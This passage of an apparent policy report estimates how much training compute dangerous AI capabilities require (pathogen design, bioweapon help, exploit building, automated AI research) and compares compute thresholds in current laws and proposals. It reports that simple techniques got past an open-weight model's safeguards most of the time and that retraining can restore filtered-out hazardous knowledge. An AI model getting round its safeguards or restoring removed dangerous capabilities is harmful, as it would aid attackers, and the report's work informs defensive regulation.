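The larger Evo 2 model has 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each one letter of DNA. The usual formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, puts its training compute at 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations. The same formula gives 4.5 × 10²³ for ESM3, which has 98 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion distinct tokens. EvolutionaryScale's own figure is more than twice that because ESM3 was trained on much of its data more than once. For ProGen3, which has 46 billion parameters and was trained on 1.5 trillion tokens, the formula gives 4 × 10²³, but the true figure is lower because the model uses only some of its parameters for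 each token.

xTrimoPGLM had crossed the threshold before Biden signed the order. The newer models don't show steady growth either, as ProGen3 came out after Evo 2 and used much less compute.

The second step of the argument for compute limits, that few actors can gather the necessary compute, is weak at the order's figure of 10²³ FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, that much compute costs about $70,000, which many university departments could afford. The larger Evo 2 costs about $1.6 million. A reporting rule can still work at 10²³ FLOP, but a prohibition would require inspectors to monitor clusters of a few dozen chips.

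The word "primarily" also left a gap. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP and spends 40 per cent of it on biological sequences and the rest on ordinary text. The biological share is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than the larger Evo 2 model used, but the training data is not primarily biological. The general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore apply, and the model used only a tenth of that.

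There is little evidence on whether 10²³ FLOP is close to the compute a dangerous capability requires. In September 2025, researchers at the Arc Institute and Stanford reported that they had used Evo 1 and the smaller version of Evo 2 to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked. Those viruses cannot infect people, so the result does not demonstrate a dangerous capability, but it is the closest thing to a public test of one at a known amount of compute. Models at or below the order's threshold succeeded, which suggests, if anything, that 10²³ was not too low.

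The European and Californian laws described earlier probably don't cover these models today. The European Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose only if it can do a wide range of tasks, which a model of DNA cannot. California's threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, over 40 times what the larger Evo 2 used.

### Why a chatbot has a different requirement

A biological sequence model uses all of its compute to learn to predict the next unit in a sequence, which is one of four letters in DNA or one of twenty common building blocks in proteins. Biology is a small part of a chatbot's training text, and the chatbot also has to learn several languages, arithmetic, programming, law and a great deal of trivia. It therefore needs far more total compute to reach a given level in biology.

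Biological sequence models and chatbots also help different people. A sequence model outputs a string of letters that only someone with training and a laboratory can use. A chatbot can explain, answer follow-up questions and help somebody who doesn't know what to ask. Making experts more capable and giving novices some of what experts know are therefore separate capabilities, and a regulator needs a compute requirement for each. A capable chatbot that can operate a sequence model would combine them, and the compute count for either model alone would then be a poor measure of what the two can do together.

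For chatbots, the evidence is mostly test scores. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to models they released that year because their tests could not rule out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

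OpenAI has not published o3's compute, but its pretraining probably took less than 10²⁶ FLOP. The loss figures in the section on estimating requirements are almost the same for o3 and GPT-4o, and GPT-4o came out in May 2024, nine months before the first model that Epoch AI knows to have passed 10²⁶ FLOP. Reinforcement learning added an unknown amount to o3's total. If requirements fall tenfold a year (the working figure for K), a developer at the end of 2026 could get the same score with around 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about what the larger Evo 2 used.

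A high score on a written test may not translate into help with laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with chatbots and some with only the internet. In the chatbot group, 5.2 per cent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent in the internet group, and the difference was not significant. The chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the models it used are now well over a year old. Still, the result means that the ceiling of 10²⁶ applies to answering questions about virology, and nobody has a figure for the compute needed to make a novice dangerous.

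### Removing hazardous biological data

A FLOP used to train a model on mouse genomes counts the same toward a compute threshold as a FLOP used to train it on dangerous viruses. Developers of biological models have made their models safer, without making them smaller, by leaving dangerous data out of training. The Arc Institute excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms when it trained Evo 2, and the model predicted the sequences of those viruses poorly. EvolutionaryScale removed viruses and certain toxins from the training data of the small ESM3 model that it released openly.

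The larger Evo 2 model used 23 times the training compute set by the 2023 threshold, but it lacks much of the ability that the threshold was presumably meant to address. A smaller model trained without leaving out any data could be more worrying even if it fell below the threshold.

It is less clear how long the removal lasts once anyone can download the model. To test this, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained language models of 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens, after filtering out text related to biological threats (*Deep Ignorance*, 2025). The filtered models did badly on questions about such threats and otherwise performed normally. The filtering also withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed, a much better result than earlier safeguards had achieved.

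That attempt to restore the knowledge used little compute, though. It took about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, compared with about 2.3 × 10²² for pretraining, and one A100 chip could do it in 11 hours at top speed. An attacker could use a hundred times as much. Finding enough of the right data is harder, and may be a serious obstacle in biology. The evidence for sequence models is less encouraging. In late 2025, Black and colleagues gave Evo 2 further training on the kind of data that the Arc Institute had left out, and the model recovered part of the missing ability.

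### How far open-weight models lag on hacking

The American and European laws set no separate compute threshold for hacking, so only the general thresholds apply. Testers have much better evidence on hacking than on biology, because a computer can check whether an attack has worked, without a laboratory.

The turning point was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) from start to finish on its own. Anthropic gave access only to selected defenders at first. Within five months, the Chinese company Z.ai had released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that was also strong at building exploits. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards 64 to 100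 per cent of the time. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this conclusion, but the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber work.

The most precise figure for the delay comes from Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which Epoch AI published in October. It uses a version of Epoch AI's general capability index that includes only cybersecurity tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give the scores behind it:

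| Model | Released | Cyber score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 157 |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | By September 2026 | 160 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 162 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 165 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | Best in October 2026 | 171 |

On hacking, GLM-5.3 scores between models from March and April, which put it six to seven months behind in mid-October. Some of the scores come from only a few tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of four months for general capability in May, so open-weight developers seem to be further behind on hacking than on most things.

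The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) got broadly similar results from its own tests. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in July 2026, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot matched a closed model from June on three new simulated networks. Neither model completed the hardest network. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed roughly the same while freely available models had become more capable.

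Half a year gives defenders time to repair software. Using the capability is already cheap. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published but not yet distributed security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for about $1,000 each, which is also the running budget in the definition of K.

### The compute behind the hacking scores

A lag in months doesn't measure how much compute a capability requires, and hardly any of the scores above come with compute figures. The only figure for Mythos comes from a forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, which speculates that Anthropic used around 10²⁷ FLOP, based on the company's total compute. The post's author looked for reliable estimates for recent models and found none.

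Z.ai has disclosed more about an earlier model, GLM-5, from February 2026. It has 40 billion active parameters and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pretraining. Judging by its version number, GLM-5.3 may be built on the same base. If so, a model with nearly the hacking ability of Mythos Preview used less pretraining compute than the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Reinforcement learning would add to the total, perhaps enough to exceed the threshold.

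The two figures differ by a factor of about 150, but the models came out only about five months apart. Algorithmic progress alone cannot explain the difference. Even at the highest published estimate, a factor of 60 a year, it would cut the compute required by a factor of only 5 or 6 in that time. Several other things could explain the rest. The guess at Mythos's training compute may be too high, and GLM-5.3 is a few points weaker. Anthropic was also training a general model, and hacking ability may have needed only part of the compute it used. Z.ai may have trained GLM-5.3 on the outputs of stronger models.

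The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes a joint British and American evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026. On a test built from 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, and K3 was far behind. On general tests, however, K3 matched a proprietary model only about three months old. The Decoder suggests distillation as an explanation, since a student model learns what its teacher's answers cover, and American companies restrict what their models will say about exploits.

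If that is right, distillation raises a model's scores on ordinary tests more than its hacking ability, so a regulator who estimates hacking ability from a general index will overestimate it for distilled models.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro and reported something that developers rarely publish, the same model with and without a particular kind of training data. It had taken cyberattack material out of the training before releasing the weights, and it also tested a version trained without those cuts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

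| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

K3 and K3.1 Pro share a base model of around 2.8 trillion parameters and differ mainly in post-training (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Moonshot gave K3.1 Pro much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task.

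This comparison separates data from compute better than most. The two versions of K3.1 Pro presumably used almost the same compute, so a FLOP count would not distinguish them, but their scores differ by 9.5 points because of the data alone. The version trained with the cyberattack material scored 57 points higher than K3, although both had the same pretraining. Removing that material took away only about a sixth of the gain.

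The remaining five-sixths came from training that was not specifically about attacks. Finding and exploiting a flaw takes the same skills as finding and fixing one, and Moonshot could hardly remove those skills from a model it sells to programmers. Biology may be different because the sequence of a dangerous virus is a specific fact that a model can't easily work out from mouse genomes, whereas a good programmer can work out a lot about attacking software. Removing data should therefore protect better against biological dangers than against hacking, and the results from *Deep Ignorance* and Moonshot are consistent with this.

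The 9.5-point drop may not be a reliable measure of the effect, because Moonshot wrote and ran the test and 90.5 per cent is close to the top of the scale. On harder tasks, the cuts might lower the score by much more. Even on this test, they doubled the share of tasks that the model failed.

Moonshot's data cuts changed less outside the company than the numbers imply. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek's model, which anyone could download, was already better at the test than the trimmed K3.1 Pro. Removing data makes one model safer than its compute suggests, but other developers who want the capability will keep the data. The compute needed to reach the capability therefore stays the same, and so does the right place for a compute limit.

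A developer whose model is above a compute threshold has a good case for an exemption from the rules about a particular capability if it can show by testing that filtering the training data has removed that capability. An open-weight developer should also have to show how easily others could restore it.

### Forecasts of the compute for transformative AI

AI that can do AI research is a less direct danger, because it could speed up the development of every other capability on a government's list and leave less time to respond to each. Forecasters have mostly asked instead about transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Automated research is one way it could come about.

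Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, is the most detailed attempt to estimate the compute needed to train transformative AI. No AI system was close to transformative at the time, so there were no test results to extrapolate from. Cotra instead compared model training to several biological processes that had produced intelligence, and gave each comparison a weight.

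| Comparison ("anchor") | What it assumes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | Training takes about as much computing as a brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural networks, in three versions | Training a network about as capable as the brain, with feedback after short, medium or long stretches of work | 65% |
| Genome | The network has about as many parameters as the genome has information | 10% |
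| Evolution | Training repeats all the computing that animals' nervous systems did over evolution | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement is higher still or follows some other rule | 10% |

The lifetime anchor estimates the computation a human brain does while growing up. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then over 32 years, or about 10⁹ seconds, it does about 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra adjusted this upwards because machines had learned less efficiently than children. At the high end, the evolution anchor came to about 10⁴¹ FLOP.

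To turn compute estimates into dates, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, that chips would keep getting cheaper, and that companies would spend more. These assumptions gave a 50 per cent chance of transformative AI by about 2050. In 2022, Cotra revised that date to about 2040.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, criticized the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works* (2021). Yudkowsky argued that brains and evolution use computation in their own ways, so we can't infer from the amount they use how much a very different design will need. Yudkowsky also cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict machines as capable as people by around 2010.

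Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of Open Philanthropy, replied that the comparisons were more useful as rough bounds than as a prediction. If even the amount of compute that evolution used becomes attainable, it is hard to believe that a lack of compute will keep AI limited. This is a reasonable defence of the forecast for someone deciding whether to worry, but it doesn't help anyone choose a compute limit, because that requires an estimate of the minimum and these anchors are closer to maximums.

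The assumption about algorithms has aged worst. Halving every two to three years means a yearly gain of about 1.3 to 1.4, and the estimates discussed earlier run from about 3 to 60 for language models. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) gives a convenient figure to try them on. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do all human cognitive work would need 10³⁶ FLOP with the methods of 2020. Six years of progress would bring that down as follows:

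| Yearly gain | Requirement in 2026 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (halving every 2.5 years) | 2 × 10³⁵ |
| 3 | 1.4 × 10³³ |
| 10 | 10³⁰ |
| 60 | 2 × 10²⁵ |

If the largest training runs today use about 10²⁷ FLOP, then under the forecast such AI might need a hundred million times that much compute, or little enough that dozens of companies could afford to train it. No plausible event in 2026 could have contradicted the forecast. A range this wide cannot be the basis for a limit, even if the estimate behind it was careful.

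### Research acceleration at Anthropic

Since then, one organisation, METR, has measured part of the effect directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent 11 weeks with access to Anthropic's internal data. They interviewed about 15 employees and looked at training compute, staff numbers, how the company uses AI, and test results for released and unreleased models.

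METR measured Anthropic's progress with the company's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests the difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

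Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the doubling. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors move faster. The tests also mainly cover tasks with clear answers. Still, METR saw the redacted evidence and was free to publish its main conclusions, so its account deserves more trust than a company's own would.

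Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the assessment, worked out what the doubling would require. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses effective compute as the measure of capability. If training compute keeps growing at its old pace and progress as a whole doubles, methods have to improve more than twice as fast. Call s the share of earlier progress that came from training compute. Then:

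speed-up in methods = (2 − s) / (1 − s)

The answer is 2.5 when s is one third and 3 when s is one half, the range Cotra considers reasonable.

Better methods come from researchers' work and from compute for experiments. If both matter equally and only the work speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Allowing for some uncertainty, Cotra assumes an improvement of 2 to 3 times, so researchers would have to work 4 to 9 times as fast. Because the easiest discoveries are made first, the speed-up needed by now may be nearer 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times, which is roughly consistent with that figure, although people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

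The same arithmetic applies to the compute requirement for every other capability. Efficiency gains compound, so if Anthropic's methods used to improve threefold a year and now improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, the yearly gain is 3²·⁵ to 3³, or about 16-fold to 27-fold. The requirement for K would fall in one year from 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to between 2 × 10²⁴ and 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At first this would be true only for Anthropic, because other developers would have to discover or copy the same methods.

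Karthik Tadepalli thinks that METR gives AI too much of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company whose researchers suddenly work faster has every reason to give them more chips, or they will sit waiting for results. The argument uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher:

software progress ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

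Labour would have to become 5.3 times as productive to make software progress 2.5 times as fast with the same research compute. If research compute grows in step with labour, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli allows for such growth and puts AI's share of the acceleration below 50 per cent.

METR's finding about training compute is compatible with this because it concerns the runs that produce models, not the experiments that come before them. If experiments are half of what drives progress, governments could slow automated research by limiting the compute that companies use for research, even if AI systems do all the thinking. A threshold on single training runs would not limit that research compute.

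### Whether any compute figure predicts automated research

No compute figure now predicts when AI will speed up research by a given amount. At most, one could say that Anthropic's models have done so and that one of them may have taken around 10²⁷ FLOP to train. That would be an upper bound on the compute needed, based on a guess about one company's model.

Better disclosure would fix only part of this problem. A hacking model is dangerous to anyone it attacks, whoever runs it. A model that is good at AI research is dangerous mainly when run by an organisation with many thousands of chips for experiments, good data and a strong model to improve. A small company could do little with the same model. The capability depends on both the model and the laboratory, so training compute cannot be the only number that matters.

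There is also no agreed threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic's safety policy, as Cotra describes it, sets the threshold at progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already crossed it. In a separate report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an earlier warning threshold. People with access to the same confidential data could not settle whether a threshold had been crossed, and a regulator with only a FLOP count could not settle it either.

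In the one published attempt to model the link, Whitfill and colleagues forecast the length of tasks that AI can do as a function of training compute and algorithms. They assume that better algorithms themselves depend on investment in compute, which rules out runaway progress from software alone. If that assumption is right, limiting compute would slow automated research too. METR's finding that training compute does not explain the acceleration counts somewhat against the assumption, and Tadepalli's argument about experiments supports it.

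The best figures for each danger, with the evidence behind them, are these:

| Danger | Best compute figure | Evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence models that help experts design pathogens | Around 10²³ FLOP | An unexplained official threshold; Evo models at or below it designed working viruses of bacteria | Low, with no public test of the dangerous capability |
| Chatbots that help novices with biological weapons | Under 10²⁶ FLOP of pretraining in 2025, for expert-level test answers only | o3's virology score, and a loss close to GPT-4o's | Low for the test, and no figure for real help |
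| Building exploits at the level of spring 2026 | Between about 7 × 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP | GLM-5's published inputs, if GLM-5.3 shares its base; a guess about Mythos | Low for compute, moderate for the lag of 4 to 7 months |
| Speeding up AI research | None that a limit could use | Biological comparisons from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP; METR's assessment of one company | Very low for compute, moderate that the speed-up is real |

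## Choosing a compute limit

A compute limit has to specify a number, but the evidence on real dangers does not give regulators a reliable one. The number also has to suit models that do not exist yet. European negotiators agreed on the AI Act's threshold in December 2023, but the duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. A limit based on this year's tests will probably apply to models built with the methods of a year or two from now.

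### From an estimate to a limit

The regulator's central estimate for K was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose that the law will take effect two years after the tests. The regulator can bring the estimate forward in two ways:

- **Threefold yearly gain:** pretraining becomes three times as efficient each year, and new post-training methods add a tenfold gain over the whole period. The requirement falls by a factor of 3² × 10 = 90, to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP.
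- **Sixtyfold yearly gain:** Scher's highest figure holds for both years. The requirement falls by a factor of 60² = 3,600, to about 1.4 × 10²² FLOP. That figure already includes post-training.

The working figure of a tenfold gain a year gives 5 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the higher result. The regulator can therefore treat 6 × 10²³ as the main estimate and 1.4 × 10²² as a stress test. They differ by a factor of 40, which matters a great deal in practice:

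| | 6 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.4 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of renting the chips, at 2024 prices | About $400,000 | About $10,000 |
| A100 chips needed for a seven-week run at 40% utilisation | About 1,000 | About 25 |

A reporting duty can work despite this gap. A threshold of 10²² FLOP covers both estimates and requires developers who have spent $7,000 or more on chips to fill in a short form. That threshold would be hard to enforce, because nobody could find all the developers who train on a few dozen chips and don't report it. A threshold of 10²³ FLOP would be easier to enforce and would still be six times below the main estimate, but it would miss K if the stress test is right.

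A ban on training above a fixed compute limit works badly when we don't know how much compute K needs. If the limit is 6 × 10²³ FLOP and K needs only 1.4 × 10²², anyone with $10,000 can lawfully build K. If the limit is 1.4 × 10²² and K needs 6 × 10²³, the ban stops a great deal of university research without adding any protection against K. That lower limit would have outlawed the DNA model Evo 1, which took 2 × 10²² FLOP to train.

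The choice of margin can also be put as a formula. Let u be the harm done for each factor of ten by which the limit is too high, and o the cost for each factor of ten by which it is too low. Raising the limit slightly adds to the harm if K's requirement is below the limit, and reduces the cost if the requirement is above it. The total expected cost is lowest when the two effects balance:

chance that the requirement is below the limit = o / (o + u)

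The original range for K, from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, makes the forecast even more uncertain. After two years, the requirement could be as low as 2.8 × 10²¹ FLOP (the bottom of the range divided by 3,600) or as high as 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP (the top divided by 90). For simplicity, we can assume each order of magnitude in between is equally likely.

For a reporting duty, missing a danger might be 19 times as bad as requiring unnecessary forms. The limit should then have a 5 per cent chance of being too high, which puts it at about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP. An unnecessary ban does much more harm than unnecessary forms because it prevents research. If the two errors are equally bad, the limit is about 8 × 10²² FLOP, and there is an even chance that K can be built legally below it. A government that wanted only a 5 per cent chance of failure would have to ban any training run that costs more than about $3,000.

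These figures are probably too low, because a sixtyfold gain two years in a row is much less likely than the calculation assumes. A better forecast would raise both limits, but a ban could be both safe and tolerable only if the forecast were far more precise than any now available.

A government that waits for test results may also set the limit too late. Open-weight models have been four to seven months behind the leaders on hacking, so two years after the first model passes the test for K, people can probably download a model that passes it too. To prevent K, the government would have to set the limit before any model had passed, using an estimate extrapolated from models that failed.

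### The limits now in force

No government is known to have chosen its threshold by estimating what a dangerous capability needs.

| Law | Compute threshold | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | The Commission can add smaller models |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | More duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Training cost, in the version passed in 2025 |

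When negotiators agreed on the European limit, the Commission explained that it would cover the most advanced models of the day, GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. In other words, the negotiators looked for a number that separated the biggest models from the rest.

The European law is the easiest of the three to correct. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of frontier AI laws, notes that the EU can directly designate a smaller model that poses a systemic risk. The Act lists what the Commission should consider when it does this, including the model's test results, its training data and how many businesses use it. The Commission can also change the 10²⁵ figure without a new law.

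CSIS traces the high thresholds in later American bills to the unexplained figure in President Biden's 2023 executive order. One of these bills was California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. California enacted SB 53 a year later. It was the first American legislation with a minimum compute threshold, according to Regulatory Oversight's *California charts the frontier with first law setting reporting and compliance requirements* (2025). SB 53 made the order's provisional figure permanent in state law, although President Trump had already revoked the order.

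More is known about why California added a revenue test. According to an early California State Assembly analysis of SB 53, legislators set it at $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. A later Assembly analysis shows that they raised it to $500 million, dropped models below the compute threshold from the bill, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition. The state can now study the number every year but needs a new law to change it.

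New York's legislature copied the 10²⁶ figure and added tests based on cost. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* puts these at about $100 million for the largest models and $5 million for some smaller ones. The smaller models were distilled from a frontier model, so legislators had noticed that a developer can acquire a capability without paying the full cost of training it. The governor signed the law in December 2025 on the basis of amendments that would bring it closer to California's.

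Illinois has enacted a frontier AI law too. Its General Assembly has considered a bill with a finding that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may pose catastrophic risks in the future, which may then require further legislation.

The American threshold would have failed to cover K from the start, because the model that took over five of the ten networks used 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, half the threshold in California's law. The European threshold would have covered that model, but two years later, on the main estimate, it would be about 18 times too high to cover everyone who could build K. The American threshold would be about 180 times too high.

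### How many models a threshold catches

A threshold has to leave regulators with a manageable number of models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning (2025) forecast how many models thresholds would cover, using trends in investment and in how developers divide their compute between models. They expect 103 to 306 models to have passed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 to have passed 10²⁶ (both 90 per cent intervals). They also expect each year to add more models than the year before.

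The forecast is broadly similar to Epoch AI's. Even the upper end might be manageable. If 120 new models passed 10²⁵ in one year and each needed a month of testing for K, ten specialist teams could do the work. Testing for each further dangerous capability would require more teams, though, and few people have the necessary skills.

Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold set relative to the largest training run. Their median forecast is that a threshold covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest training compute so far would capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. Such a rule would keep the regulator's workload steady and would not affect small companies.

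For K, however, a moving threshold moves in the wrong direction. If the largest run today is 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold starts at 10²⁶. If compute grows fourfold a year, the threshold reaches 1.6 × 10²⁷ after two years, when K needs perhaps 6 × 10²³. A moving threshold is therefore good for finding new dangers but gets steadily worse at containing known ones.

Heim and Koessler agree that it is not obvious which way a threshold should move. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. It could be raised if tests show that the models above it are harmless, or if so many small companies cross it that oversight becomes too expensive. They add that the right level depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can withstand an attack. A government might reasonably raise a threshold for hacking after companies have fixed their software, even if the compute requirement for hacking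 has fallen.

One solution is to use two kinds of threshold, a moving one for new dangers and a falling one for each danger that testers have already found. No law uses both yet.

### Anthropic's proposal

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for American legislation on the most serious risks from AI. It would apply to a developer who meets both of these conditions:

- it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP
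- it earns more than $500 million a year from AI, or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development

These developers would have to test their models for four dangers (biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and automated research), publish the results and let independent evaluators examine the models. Anthropic says it based the thresholds on its current understanding of what it takes to train potentially dangerous models, but does not publish an estimate for any of the four dangers. It expects the compute requirement to fall, and suggests an annual review by a government agency and perhaps a later threshold based on capabilities.

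AI safety advocates and David Sacks both attacked a draft bill by Anthropic that leaked in October. The advocates thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop, and Anthropic promised to revise it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Sacks objected to the compute threshold. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but warned that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. When Sacks returned to the subject in November, EconoTimes reported a further argument, that rich companies can absorb compliance costs more easily and would gain an advantage over smaller rivals.

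Sacks is right about the trend. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP gets cheaper every year, and Kumar and Manning's forecast implies that at least a hundred models will have passed that mark by the end of 2028. But his objection to the June framework is weak, because the framework exempts a startup that crosses 10²⁵ FLOP until it has $500 million in revenue or a $1 billion research budget. The objection would be much stronger against a law that used 10²⁵ FLOP as its only criterion.

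The exemption creates the opposite problem, because a company that trained K for $35 million at the start of the example, or for $400,000 two years later, could be far too small for Anthropic's framework to cover. Lowering the compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ would not change that, since such a company would still fail the money test. Anthropic and Sacks are arguing about the compute threshold, but for K the money test matters more.

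California may adopt the lower threshold anyway. Legislators introduced AB 1 on 7 December 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarises the bill as a tougher SB 53 with a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, real enforcement and evaluators working inside the companies.

### A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP everywhere. They admit that nobody knows at what level training becomes dangerous. They set the limit well below the compute used to train the leading models because they believe that setting it too high could end in human extinction, and they would let the treaty's technical body revise it.

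In the formula's terms, they think u is so much larger than o that almost any chance of setting the limit too high is unacceptable. Anyone who shares their view of the danger should find a low limit reasonable, even with very poor evidence, but someone who thinks extinction is unlikely will see the ban on models like Beam, which used more than three times the limit for pretraining alone, as an enormous sacrifice for little benefit. Better estimates of compute would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how likely extinction is.

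The treaty supports its FLOP limit with a limit on hardware. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a registered facility open to monitoring. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s running at their top 16-bit speed would take about two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP, but only about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, where the treaty's monitoring begins.

Even the 10²⁴ limit is too high for K after two years if methods keep improving at the assumed rate. The drafters anticipate this and would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. Governments would then have to decide which computer science research people may do and publish, and research is much harder to inspect than a building full of chips.

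### California's cap on research compute

Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act (SB 27) in California on 7 December 2026. The bill, a response to the acceleration in AI research, would limit how companies divide their compute. In November, the state had recommended a state power to cap AI that designs its own successors, mandatory safety standards, and an emergency power to shut models down, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

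*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main restrictions, both starting on 1 April 2027. The first would limit the percentage of a company's compute that it could use for frontier AI research and development, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank for now. The second would require a company to wait for a set period after finishing a new model before using it to automate its own research, though it could sell the model to customers in the meantime.

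The restrictions would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier research and development in the past year and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reports that the bill targets the five fastest-moving companies and that the state's emergency services office would adjust the caps every quarter. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the companies would have to publish monthly reports on how they split their compute among research, reducing risks and serving customers.

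Like Dean and Larsen's proposal, the cap doesn't depend on an estimate for any particular capability. If Tadepalli is right that research compute explains much of Anthropic's recent acceleration, the cap would also limit one of the main causes of that acceleration.

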